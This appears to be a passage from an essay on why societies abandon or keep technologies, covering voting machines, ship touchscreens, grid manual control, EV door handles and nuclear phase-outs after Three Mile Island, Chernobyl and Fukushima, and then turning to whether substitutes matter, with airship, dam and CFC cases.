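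The decision has survived several challenges. In June 2016 the lower house rejected a bill for new experiments, according to an update to cyberwar.nl's *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015). The next year, the interior minister ordered officials to count everything by hand after an expert described weaknesses in the software that added up the results (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch election votes to be counted by hand*, 2017). Members of the farmers' party BBB asked in the Tweede Kamer (2025) whether cheaper and better technology now justified another look at voting computers.

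Voters in the 2025 Dutch general election still marked paper ballots with red pencils. The ballots listed 27 parties and 1,166 candidates, and counters had to unfold them one by one (Associated Press, 2025). In the local elections of March 2026, almost twenty years after the country gave up voting machines, eleven municipalities tried a smaller paper ballot (DutchNews.nl, 2026). NL Times' *Eleven municipalities to test smaller ballot in municipal elections next year* reports that the town of Borne had already left the trial, partly because it thought too many votes were invalid.

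### Germany and Ireland

On 3 March 2009 Germany's highest court ruled against voting machines, although there was no sign that any had failed. The case arose from two complaints about the 2005 federal election, in which 39 voting districts had used machines, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. Its press release, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), explains that the machines stored votes only electronically, so neither voters nor polling staff could tell whether a machine had recorded a vote correctly.

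The judges held that official testing could not make up for the lack of a public check, because trust in the result depends on citizens being able to follow the process themselves. Machines prevent some accidental errors in marking and counting ballots, but the judges did not think this justified giving up the check. They also rejected speed as a justification, since the constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and paper ballots had usually produced a provisional one within hours. They let the result of the 2005 election stand.

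The ruling still allowed machines that also produce a record voters can check. But the Federal Returning Officer's page on *Voting machines* (2022) describes them as usable only up to 2005. The existing machines could not meet the ruling's standard, so it worked much like a ban. Only a small part of the country had used them, so most German voters did not have to change how they voted.

Ireland gave up its voting machines after trying them in only three constituencies, in 2002. The government had hoped for instant results under a complicated voting system and bought 7,500 machines from Nedap, but security concerns prevented a national launch. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pencils, not pixels* reports that the prime minister, Bertie Ahern, warned in 2006 that the country would be a laughing stock with its "stupid oul pencils". His successors decided in 2009 to scrap the machines. The government's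 news service, MerrionStreet, put the money spent at €54.756 million by January 2012. The Irish Times' *E-voting machines to be scrapped* reports that a recycling company then bought all the machines for €70,267, half the annual cost of storing them.

The company has since destroyed the machines, so any Irish government that wanted electronic voting would have to start again. Ireland is a better example of a government accepting a sunk cost than of a society giving up something useful, because its voters had never come to depend on the machines.

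### Paper records in the United States

American officials moved more slowly and did not go back as far. In 2014 about a quarter of voters lived in places where voting equipment left no paper record. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says Russian cyberattacks on election infrastructure in 2016 drew attention to a weakness experts had worried about for years. Congress gave the states $380 million in 2018 and another $425 million in 2020 for election security, and many used the money to replace paperless machines.

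| Year | Voters with access to a paper record |
|---|---:|
| 2014 | About 75% |
| 2016 | 78% |
| 2020 | 91% |
| 2024 | Nearly 99% |

The first and last rows are Brennan Center estimates. The other two are 100 per cent minus the share of registered voters on paperless machines in Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’*, so small differences between rows mean little. A separate measure, the share of votes that left a paper record, was 82 per cent in 2016, and the Brennan Center expected it to be about 98 per cent in 2024. Some of the early rise came from more people voting by mail in 2020 rather than from new equipment. Mail voting fell again in 2024, but *US Election Assistance Commission Releases 2024 Election Administration and Voting* (2025) still found that over 98 per cent of election jurisdictions used equipment with a paper ballot or an auditable paper record. The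 Brennan Center expected three states to use some paperless machines that year.

Most of these places still use electronics. Voters may mark a ballot by hand and feed it to a scanner, or choose on a screen that prints a record. The Dutch commission rejected scanners for Dutch elections, partly because the huge ballots did not fit them, and noted that scanners could also be manipulated. With a paper record, officials can at least check the electronic count. The American change is partly a repair of electronic voting, and voters lost very little by it because they kept the quick count that the Dutch gave up.

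### Touchscreens on a destroyer

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. Its captain ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles. While making the change on touchscreens, the crew transferred the steering by mistake. They also unlinked the two propellers' throttles, which had been moving together. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. When the lee helmsman tried to slow the ship, he slowed only the port propeller, and the destroyer swung towards the tanker. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports ten deaths, 48 injuries and more than $223 million in damage from the collision.

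The steering had worked the whole time, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. But the crew were running the system in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. In its full report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the board also concluded that the design of the touchscreens had made the crew's errors more likely (quoted in Task & Purpose). A sailor with a hand on two physical levers can feel that they have moved apart, which isn't possible on a touchscreen.

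The board blamed the collision less on the screens than on poor training, inadequate procedures and the Navy's failure to oversee either. It also found that nobody on the bridge was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. The collision looks a lot like one of Perrow's system accidents, although better training might have prevented it. The Navy changed the controls anyway. The crews it surveyed preferred physical throttles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*.

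The older equipment was easy to find because most Navy vessels still had mechanical throttles, according to a passage from the board's report in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*. The Navy mainly gave up the ability to move controls between stations on the bridge, which had helped cause the accident. The damage to a single ship suggests that new throttles would pay for themselves if they prevented even a few collisions. In August 2019, the Navy planned to refit its destroyers over the next 18 to 24 months, according to Fox News' *Navy scrapping touchscreen controls on destroyers after deadly collisions* (2019). That schedule would have ended in 2021, but the plan does not show how many ships the Navy has refitted by 2026.

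### Running a power grid by hand

In December 2015 hackers attacked the control systems of Ukraine's power grid and cut off more than 225,000 people. Operators restored service fairly quickly by hand, according to PubKGroup, a legal news service. The U.S. *Senate Report 116-71* says that Ukraine still relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did, and that the attack could well have been worse otherwise.

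Ukraine had never entirely given up manual control, and it seems to have been saved more by incomplete modernisation than by foresight. Two American senators, Angus King and Jim Risch, wanted US utilities to regain some of the same protection deliberately. Their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, introduced in an earlier form in 2016, called for a two-year pilot programme on analog, nondigital and physical systems, according to Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018). Utility Dive explains that the aim was to isolate the grid's most important controls, including through procedures that human operators carry out. Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of a defence bill, SecurityWeek reports.

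The 2018 version allowed $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group to assess the results. The money was for research at national laboratories, and utilities did not have to install anything. The pilot's two years are long over, and the Act does not show that American utilities have brought back manual control. Its analog backups would also be a form of repair, since utilities would add them to a digital grid. Perrow's warning about extra safeguards applies only weakly to a hand switch that is not connected to the network. The lasting expense would be staff, because a hand switch is useful only if a utility employs enough people who have practised using it.

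### Door handles and dashboard buttons

Many electric cars have door handles that lie flush with the body and pop out electronically. TechNode's *China becomes first country to ban hidden car door handles* (2026) lists three problems with them: they may not unlock if the electronics fail, they can freeze, and some are too weak. In March 2025 a crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 electric car killed three people in China, and regulators began to draft a rule. In October another SU7 caught fire after a collision. Police suspected that the driver had been drunk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). Bystanders could not open the doors to get him out, and he died.

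China's industry ministry announced the standard in February 2026, making China the first country to ban concealed handles on passenger vehicles, according to *Concealed door handle ban to boost safety* (Li, 2026). From 1 January 2027, cars must have mechanical releases inside and out. Models already approved have until January 2029, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *China bans hidden door handles on EVs*. As of October 2026, the rule was final but not yet in force.

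Carmakers will bear the initial cost. One person familiar with design at a Chinese manufacturer guessed that it could exceed 100 million yuan per model, according to CarSifu's *China's ban on concealed door handles to start from Jan 1, 2027*. Spread over 100,000 cars, that would be 1,000 yuan each. About 60 per cent of the 100 best-selling new-energy cars had concealed handles in April 2025. But drivers lose mainly a sleek look, and the other 40 per cent sold well without it.

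Euro NCAP, an independent body that rates car safety in Europe, took a much smaller step in the same direction. Its 2026 tests assess whether common functions have physical buttons, and it cites consumer feedback about distraction as the reason. The European Transport Safety Council writes in *Euro NCAP* that manufacturers must provide such controls to get a top rating. Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026* says only that five stars will be harder to get without them.

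The scoring rules support the weaker statement. In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026), vehicle controls are worth 5 of the 100 points for safe driving. A manufacturer earns one of those 5 points only if the indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, emergency call and horn all have physical controls. Another 1.5 points require physical controls for some other functions, such as the front wipers and full beam. The remaining 2.5 cover music, phone calls, navigation, heating, windows and similar functions, and a manufacturer can earn them with touch and voice controls. A car without any physical controls would therefore lose at most 2.5 points under this heading.

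### What the returns have in common

In nearly every case the older method was still in use somewhere. Amsterdam could print ballots in three weeks because Dutch officials still knew how to run a paper election. The Navy had mechanical throttles on other ships. Ukraine's operators could still work by hand, whereas American utilities had to study how to do so. People who have lost a skill or a supplier cannot go back quickly, even if everyone agrees they should.

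The quickest returns also needed only a few people to agree. A minister, a cabinet and a court settled the Dutch case, judges settled the German one, and one ministry wrote the Chinese rule. In the United States, states and local governments each had to replace their own voting equipment, and the change was not quite complete after eight years.

These changes sacrificed little output. Paper ballots could still elect parliaments, and destroyers and cars still ran with physical controls. The Dutch vote about once a year on average, so a slow count does little more than keep polling staff up late. By contrast, a bank that went back to paper ledgers would be slowed down every working day.

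These conditions make a return easier but do not cause it. The Dutch could have gone back to paper at any time during the decades they used voting machines. Most American water plants kept chlorine gas even though bleach was available and local managers could choose it. Someone also had to see a reason to act, and the reasons varied.

| Case | Before the decision | Who decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
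| Dutch voting machines | Demonstration of risk | Ministers, parliament and a court | About one year |
| German voting machines | Legal complaints; no sign of tampering | Constitutional Court | Over three years |
| Irish voting machines | Security concerns after a pilot | Government | Seven years |
| American paper records | Cyberattacks on election infrastructure | Congress, states and local officials | Two years to the first federal money |
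| Destroyer throttles | Ten deaths | Navy | Two years |
| American grid study | Blackout in another country | Congress | Four years |
| Chinese door handles | Fatal crashes | Industry ministry | Eleven months from the March 2025 crash |
| Euro NCAP's button points | Complaints about distraction | Rating body | No single trigger |

The decisions on throttles and Chinese door handles followed deaths, and the grid study followed a blackout, but the Dutch, German and Irish governments gave up voting machines without a proven false count. The losers of an election need to believe that they lost, so credible doubt about the count damages the election even if every vote was recorded correctly. Demonstrating a risk may not be enough for other technologies. A car with a dangerous door handle can still be driven, and Chinese regulators started drafting their rule only after three people had died.

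## Whether accidents caused countries to leave nuclear power

A single ban is rarely enough to establish whether an accident caused it, because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the accident. Nuclear power allows a better test because many countries learned of the same accidents and then made different choices. About thirty countries had reactors or were interested in building them when the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened.

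### Three accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, when a water pump stopped. A relief valve stuck open, the control panel did not show it, and the operators cut the flow of cooling water because they did not realise how much was escaping. About half of the core melted. People living within 16 kilometres received about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation, according to an estimate in Csereklyei's *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013). Europeans normally receive about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources. American utilities later cancelled dozens of reactors, and a referendum in Sweden led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010.

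On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether the turbines, still spinning after a shutdown, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, and in this type of reactor the reaction speeds up when the cooling water boils. Explosions lifted the reactor's cover, and graphite burned for ten days. The reactor had no proper containment building, partly because one would have doubled the cost. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and later resettled another 200,000. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987.

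The Fukushima reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. About an hour later, a 14-metre wave crossed the 5.7-metre sea wall and flooded the generators that ran the cooling. Three reactors melted down, and about 85,000 people had to leave their homes, although the plant released less than a third as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Japan suspended its reactors and Germany returned to an earlier plan to close its own, but China and the United States changed little.

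The severity of a nuclear accident is a poor predictor of how governments responded. Three Mile Island and the 1969 reactor failure at Lucens, Switzerland, are both level 5 accidents on the seven-level international scale. Csereklyei finds that the Lucens accident had no negative effect on nuclear construction. The 1957 explosion of a Soviet waste store at Kyshtym was a level 6 accident, but it happened on a military site and received very little press coverage anywhere.

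### American orders fell before 1979

Before Three Mile Island, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45 per cent. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again, partly because an official report put the accident back in the news. Many people had also just seen *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown that opened less than two weeks before the accident. After Chernobyl, American opposition rose another five points to 49 per cent, a record at the time.

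The American nuclear programme was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident frightened voters in 1979. Demand for large power stations had grown by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the 1960s but turned down after the oil crisis of 1973. Inflation made big projects expensive, and federal and state regulators each did their own reviews. Worldwide, construction starts had already dropped sharply by 1977. AI Impacts knew of no completed American reactor that began construction after 1978, apart from two at Vogtle in Georgia.

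In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) still blame the accident for the American halt, although they cite an earlier finding by Hultman and Koomey that 40 per cent of cancellations came before Three Mile Island. They point out that utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. This is a good argument, because cancelling a planned reactor costs little, while abandoning a half-built one means writing off hundreds of millions of dollars.

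Around 1979, nuclear power in the United States lost political support and became more expensive to finance. In March President Carter was still asking for faster licensing, and by April he was calling nuclear power a last resort. His commission of inquiry recommended abolishing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and postponing new operating licences. Real interest rates also began to rise that year and stayed high through the 1980s, which made every unfinished reactor more expensive to finish. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Some of the extra cost probably came from the rules that followed the accident, because most of these reactors were still under construction in 1979. The figures are therefore not proof that costs had already risen before the accident, although critics of the accident explanation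 sometimes treat them as such.

Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the Three Mile Island accident had not happened. They compare the real United States with a synthetic one, built like the synthetic Germany in the emissions studies, and attribute every later difference between the two to the accident. American private utilities had ordered many different designs, each with its own licence, while France bought standard reactors from a few suppliers. American utilities were also cancelling orders before the accident in 1979, so 200 is probably far too high.

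Organised groups had also opposed nuclear plants for years. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states whose politics favoured environmental protection, but coal plants did not. High wages or expensive land should have raised the cost of coal plants there too, so the difference suggests that opponents raised the cost of nuclear plants. Many leading environmentalists preferred coal at the time.

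The accident therefore probably led utilities to cancel many half-built reactors, but it came too late to explain why they had stopped ordering new ones. The United States also did not leave nuclear power. It kept most of its existing reactors, which still supplied about 20 per cent of its electricity in 2023.

### Germany decided twice

The German anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s with local opposition to a plant at Wyhl, in the south-west. National organisations and the Green Party grew out of such protests. Stricter rules were also making German reactors more expensive, and nobody began building a new one after 1982, four years before Chernobyl.

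After Chernobyl, German states gave contradictory advice about eating fresh salad and replacing playground sand. Clean Energy Wire reports that the contradictions started a wide debate about the risks, and that Chernobyl became a symbol of the demand to close the country's reactors. But the government did not adopt a phase-out until 2000, when the Greens were in a coalition with the Social Democrats and there had been no major accident for 14 years.

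Chancellor Angela Merkel later formed a government without either party and let the reactors run longer. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, her government suspended those extensions, and three months later it committed to ending nuclear power by 2022. The government cannot have learned much in that time about what had gone wrong in Japan. The United Nations committee on radiation started its investigation in May 2011 and published its first report in 2013.

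Fukushima very likely caused Germany to reverse course in 2011, since Merkel had just moved in the opposite direction. But the accident explains the timing of the decision much better than it explains why Germany was ready to make it. Merkel was returning to a policy that her opponents had made law and that much of the public still wanted. A government in a country without that history would have had to devise a phase-out from scratch in three months.

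### Italy and Sweden asked the voters

In a 1987 referendum, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and 70 to 80 per cent took the anti-nuclear side on each. Italy had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called the phase-out a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. After Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in another referendum.

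Italy is the best evidence that accidents cause countries to leave nuclear power. Both referendums came soon after an accident, and voters made the decision, rather than a small party with influence over a coalition. But public opinion also turned against nuclear power in Britain. The share of people who wanted more of it fell from 34 per cent in March 1986 to 18 per cent in May, while the share who wanted to build no more stations, or to close the existing ones, rose from 53 to 75 per cent. Britain held no referendum and kept its nuclear industry. The Italian result therefore depended on who made the decision as well as on how people felt.

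Sweden shows that a referendum may not settle nuclear policy either. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei reviews, concluded that Sweden would not have held a referendum without Three Mile Island, but that the parties called one largely because of their short-term interests. After the vote, the government allowed new plants to load fuel and others to go ahead. Chernobyl brought immense public pressure for a faster phase-out, but the ruling coalition did not agree to one. At the end of 2010, the original deadline for the phase-out, about two-thirds of Sweden's plants were still running.

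### Why France carried on

France responded to the 1973 oil crisis with the Messmer plan, a programme to produce most of its electricity from nuclear power. The government announced it without a public or parliamentary debate. By the mid-1980s, reactors supplied about 65 to 70 per cent of French electricity.

Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet asked scientists and social scientists in France and the Netherlands about nuclear power, and the French respondents saw more risk in it and viewed it more negatively than the Dutch did. Academics may differ from other voters, but this result makes it hard to believe that the French were unusually relaxed about nuclear power. France also had large anti-nuclear protests, but the protesters lacked a strong party on their side and a place in the political system where they could block the programme.

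France and Britain received similar levels of fallout from Chernobyl, and officials in both countries assured people they were safe. In France, according to Clean Energy Wire, Chernobyl came to symbolise distrust of central government, but it never became a symbol in Britain. Both countries were more centralised than Germany, so they had fewer authorities that could contradict one another in public.

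France's dependence on its reactors is a rival explanation for why it kept them. Replacing the source of two-thirds of a country's electricity is difficult and expensive, whatever protesters do, and this dependence probably weakened the French opposition. But dependence does not prevent a government from deciding to leave nuclear power. Belgium got about half of its electricity from reactors and still decided in 2003 to phase them out.

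### Did reactions follow the fallout?

*The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) used data on protests in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland to show that the strength of each country's reaction to Chernobyl did not depend on how badly the radiation had affected it. This suggests that fear of radiation did not drive the response. Public support for nuclear power was also similar, but the German anti-nuclear movement largely stopped construction while the French one failed. The German movement had allies among environmentalists and peace campaigners and in the Green Party, while French opponents were more isolated.

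Four countries are a small sample, and an earlier comparison reached a different result. *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) traced the connections between fallout, official policies and public opinion, and found that public and official responses in the Western democracies were roughly proportional to people's exposure, with some significant exceptions.

The two findings can both be right. A government that measures more radiation will warn more people about food, and people who hear the warnings will worry more. Protest marches and campaigns that last until the next election require an organisation, but this worry does not. Exposure may explain how much people worried in the summer of 1986, but not what their governments did with their reactors over the next twenty years. Csereklyei found no clear relation between the distance from Chernobyl to a country's capital and how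 long the accident held back its nuclear construction.

Opinion after Fukushima followed a similar pattern. Support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Japan and in countries where people were already arguing about nuclear energy. Press freedom made no difference to the size of the fall, which doesn't quite fit one explanation of the response to Chernobyl. Wang, Makarin and Qian report in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that democracies had more news coverage of Chernobyl, and suggest that public fear helped to reduce nuclear investment in those countries. But press freedom may have mattered less by 2011, when even people in countries without a free press could see pictures of the explosions.

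### Measuring the effect on construction

Csereklyei's study covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She estimated how much reactor capacity each country would begin building in a year, given its energy use and construction in the previous year, and looked for a drop after each accident. Three Mile Island had no measurable effect worldwide but a strong one in the United States. Chernobyl clearly reduced construction starts worldwide, even when she allowed for a steady downward trend.

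She estimates that countries would have started 82 per cent more capacity a year without Chernobyl. This estimate is not reliable. In at least half of her observations, a country started no reactor. Because zero has no logarithm, she added one megawatt to every observation, and the percentage depends heavily on that arbitrary choice. She also let each accident's effect last for a different length of time in each country. She ran 30,504 regressions per country to choose the best combination of periods, then used those periods to test whether the accidents mattered, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

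She acknowledges that some of the individual results are plainly wrong. In her model, the small Swiss accident at Lucens reduces construction in China until 2004. Chernobyl reduces French construction until 2009, although France had by then built more capacity than it needed for its minimum demand. Even the strong American result is less informative than it looks, because her variable for Three Mile Island covers every year from 1979 to 2009 and so would include the effects of anything else that began at about the same time and lasted.

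*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024, preliminary draft) compares the growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. On average, countries added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. The drop was 0.7 in the 15 democracies, with no drop in the other 19 countries. Adjusted for national income, the drop was 1.2 in the democracies and 0.3 in the others.

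A reactor starts operating many years after a utility orders it. Growth in the number of American reactors stopped soon after Chernobyl mainly because utilities had stopped ordering them in the 1970s. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023) attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays. Delays could explain why some reactors opened late, but not the absence of reactors that nobody had ordered. Oil prices had also collapsed shortly before Chernobyl, after Saudi Arabia tripled its output, so comparing growth before and after the accident cannot separate the effect of cheap oil from the effect of fear.

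In the same draft, Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. They multiply 0.3 missing reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 reactors, and then by about 816,000 years of life per reactor. The estimate is almost certainly too high, and they themselves warn against taking it literally. The figure per reactor comes from pollution in the city nearest a whole power station, and many stations have several reactors. They also attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, although American construction starts had ended eight years before the accident.

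### Who used the accident

Their evidence about lobbying is more useful, because it shows how opponents of nuclear power used Chernobyl. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in Congress between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. After the accident they were less likely to, and the change came almost entirely from close votes. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident also published more articles against nuclear power after it.

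Some of this depends on how the researchers classified the bills. For example, they count a bill to create permanent storage for nuclear waste as anti-nuclear, though the industry needed somewhere to put its waste. American reactor orders had already stopped, so the lobbying did not cause the halt and at most made a revival harder.

The British evidence is cleaner. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and the government wanted nuclear power partly to reduce its reliance on coal miners. After Chernobyl, the mining-sponsored members made about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than the accident alone would explain. They did not speak more about hospitals, clean water or health in general, and members sponsored by other unions showed no similar change. For several months after the accident, the mining-sponsored members spoke against nuclear power about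 as often as everyone else, and they began to do so more often only in 1987, as an election approached. If fear alone had driven them, the increase should have begun in May 1986, just after the accident.

A central board, not the people giving speeches, decided most British nuclear policy. But the miners had wanted to protect coal long before Chernobyl, and the accident gave them a better argument for doing so.

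### Cause or opportunity

Accidents might make countries leave nuclear power directly, by showing people a danger they had underestimated, or they might give an existing opposition the chance to win. Germany should react strongly under either explanation, but the predictions differ for countries with no organised opposition. If accidents cause exits directly, those countries should leave about as often as others with similar reactors and exposure. If accidents mainly provide an opportunity, those countries should keep their reactors, while countries with a strong opposition may decide to leave even without a recent accident.

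| Decision | Latest of the three accidents | Years since |
|---|---|---:|
| Sweden, 1980: referendum and phase-out | Three Mile Island | 1 |
| Italy, 1987: referendum, then closures | Chernobyl | 1 |
| Germany, 2000: gradual phase-out | Chernobyl | 14 |
| Belgium, 2003: phase-out | Chernobyl | 17 |
| Germany, 2011: faster phase-out | Fukushima | Less than 1 |
| Italy, 2011: no new reactors | Fukushima | Less than 1 |

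Four of these six decisions came within about a year of an accident. Only about five of the 33 years from 1979 to 2011 were that close to one, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, even in such a small sample. But Germany and Belgium first decided to leave long after Chernobyl, which is hard to explain if accidents are the main cause.

The Soviet Union is a harder test because its people suffered the worst accident, Chernobyl, and had no legal way to organise against nuclear power. The industry stayed fairly stable until the late 1980s, when political liberalisation allowed people to protest. Huge demonstrations followed in Ukraine in 1989, three years after the accident. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* explains that the crowds were so large because opposing reactors had become a way to oppose Soviet rule. After independence, Ukrainians no longer had that motive,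 and the country badly needed the electricity. The Kennan Institute observes that nations closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than others, and reports that reactors supply more than half of Ukraine's power.

Most other countries without a strong opposition also kept their reactors, but they differed from Germany in other ways. China and South Korea needed much more electricity every year, and governments that suppress protest often own the power companies too. The small slowdown that Makarin and colleagues found outside the democracies is also hard to interpret, because ten of those 19 countries belonged to the Soviet bloc, where demand for energy collapsed after 1990. France is the most useful comparison because it was a rich democracy with a protest movement, and it still kept building until it had more capacity than it needed.

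Japan fits the direct explanation better. It suspended all its reactors after Fukushima, even though the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and faced similar waves, had a higher sea wall and shut down safely. Officials can learn much more about their own regulator, companies and coast from an accident at home than from one abroad, especially if the foreign accident involves a type of reactor they do not use. Csereklyei also concludes that an accident is most likely to have a lasting effect in the country where it happens.

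For countries elsewhere, the opportunity explanation is better supported. It accounts for the German decision in 2000, the weak response in France and the delayed protests in Ukraine. But it is easy to misuse, because almost every democracy had some opponents of nuclear power, and anyone can find an organised opposition after a country has left. A fair test should measure the opponents' strength before the accident, such as their seats in parliament or their record of stopping plants. The opposition in Germany was clearly strong by this standard. Italy is less certain, and its voters might have rejected nuclear power in 1987 after only a short campaign.

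Most governments responded to Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, by fixing problems rather than giving up nuclear power. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type to shut down faster and be less unstable, and eleven were still running when Csereklyei wrote. Governments also agreed to notify one another of accidents. According to GZERO Media (2026), the world's nuclear capacity continued to rise after Chernobyl, though more slowly.

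## Whether a substitute has to be at hand

Chernobyl did far more harm than the fire that destroyed the German airship Hindenburg in 1937. Yet most countries kept their reactors, while passenger travel by hydrogen airship ended. An obvious explanation is that travellers had other ways to cross the Atlantic, whereas a country that closes its reactors has to replace a lot of electricity. If that is the usual pattern, societies give up a dangerous technology only when they have a substitute.

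### Why a list of abandonments is not enough

Suppose a researcher finds ten technologies that societies gave up after disasters, and nine of them had a good substitute. To tell whether substitutes matter, the researcher also has to look at the technologies that societies kept. If 90 of 100 kept technologies also had substitutes, societies gave up 9 of the 99 technologies with a substitute and 1 of the 11 without one. Both rates are one in eleven, so having a substitute made no difference. If only 20 of the 100 had substitutes, societies gave up 9 of the 29 technologies with a substitute and 1 of the 81 without one, and having a substitute looks very important.

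A list of abandoned technologies cannot show why societies abandoned some technologies and kept others, because it leaves out the ones they kept. The lists that Maas and Grace compiled have this selection problem, however long they are.

It is better to start with disasters and look at what happened next. Roush's *Catastrophe and Control* (1994) did this for two American blackouts, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl. He concluded that citizens used what they learned to press for safety improvements and for more say over large technical systems. Nobody gave up electricity grids. But five famous disasters are not a fair sample either, because a disaster becomes famous partly through the political reaction to it.

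### The R101, the Hindenburg and the Comet

Britain's airships and its first jet airliner make a useful comparison, because their accidents killed similar numbers of people and had opposite results.

In 1924 the British government began a scheme to link the empire by passenger airship. It paid for two large ships. An Air Ministry team designed the R101, and a subsidiary of the arms company Vickers built the R100. The R100 flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. On 5 October the R101 crashed in northern France on its way to India, killing 48 people. The cabinet abandoned airship development in August 1931, and the R100 was scrapped although it was sound.

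The crash was one of several reasons. Officials had already realised that neither ship would pay its way on the planned routes, and they were planning a larger one. By 1931 the Depression had also made money scarce. Few people would miss the service, which had not yet begun and, under the plan for 1935, would have run to Karachi and Montreal only once a month. Liners already made both journeys, though much more slowly.

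The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people in New Jersey in May 1937. Unlike the British airships, the Hindenburg had already carried passengers across the Atlantic in a regular service. Aeroplanes did not offer such a service until 1939, so the eventual substitute was not quite ready. But people in the industry expected aeroplanes to take over, and ocean liners kept running in the meantime.

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. One broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing 35 people, and another broke up south of Naples in April, killing 21. Airlines grounded the Comet, and investigators traced both crashes to metal fatigue. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft and kept making it until 1964.

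Having a substitute is not enough to make people give up a technology. Airlines kept pursuing jets even though nearly all air passengers in 1954 still flew in propeller aircraft and could have continued to do so. This was partly because engineers could find and fix the Comet's fault, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Britain gave up airships when it already had one that worked. The more important difference is probably that airlines expected a great deal from jets, which were much faster than anything else they could buy, while the government had come to expect little from airships. Britain also could not have ended jet travel alone, since Boeing flew its own prototype in July 1954.

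### Dams after Banqiao

In August 1975 Typhoon Nina struck the Chinese province of Henan, and the Banqiao Dam and 61 others collapsed. Over five million houses collapsed, and estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to 240,000. Even the lowest estimate is more than 500 times the death toll of the R101. China kept building dams, and by 2000 it was operating 22,104 dams more than 15 metres high.

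A large dam is hard to give up because it may supply irrigation, electricity and flood protection at once. A government can replace the electricity by burning coal, but people downstream still need protection from the river. Banqiao Dam also had an obvious repair, which was to add sluice gates. The hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended 12, but the builders installed only five, and Chen, who kept criticising the dam-building policy, lost his place on the project.

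Chen was an engineer inside the system and did not lead a movement. A public campaign like the one against German reactors was hardly possible in China in 1975, so the country had no organised opposition to its dams. It also had no good substitute for them, and either of these could explain why it kept them.

### Did CFC producers already have substitutes?

CFCs are the best-documented case, but people disagree about what substitutes producers had in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to cut CFC production.

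The treaty followed scientific research, not an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Nobody could count deaths from the thinning, but it lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

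Americans gave up most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, when damage to the ozone layer was still a theory. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that almost every American company had switched before the government banned non-essential uses in 1978. The switch was easy because the alternatives were cheaper.

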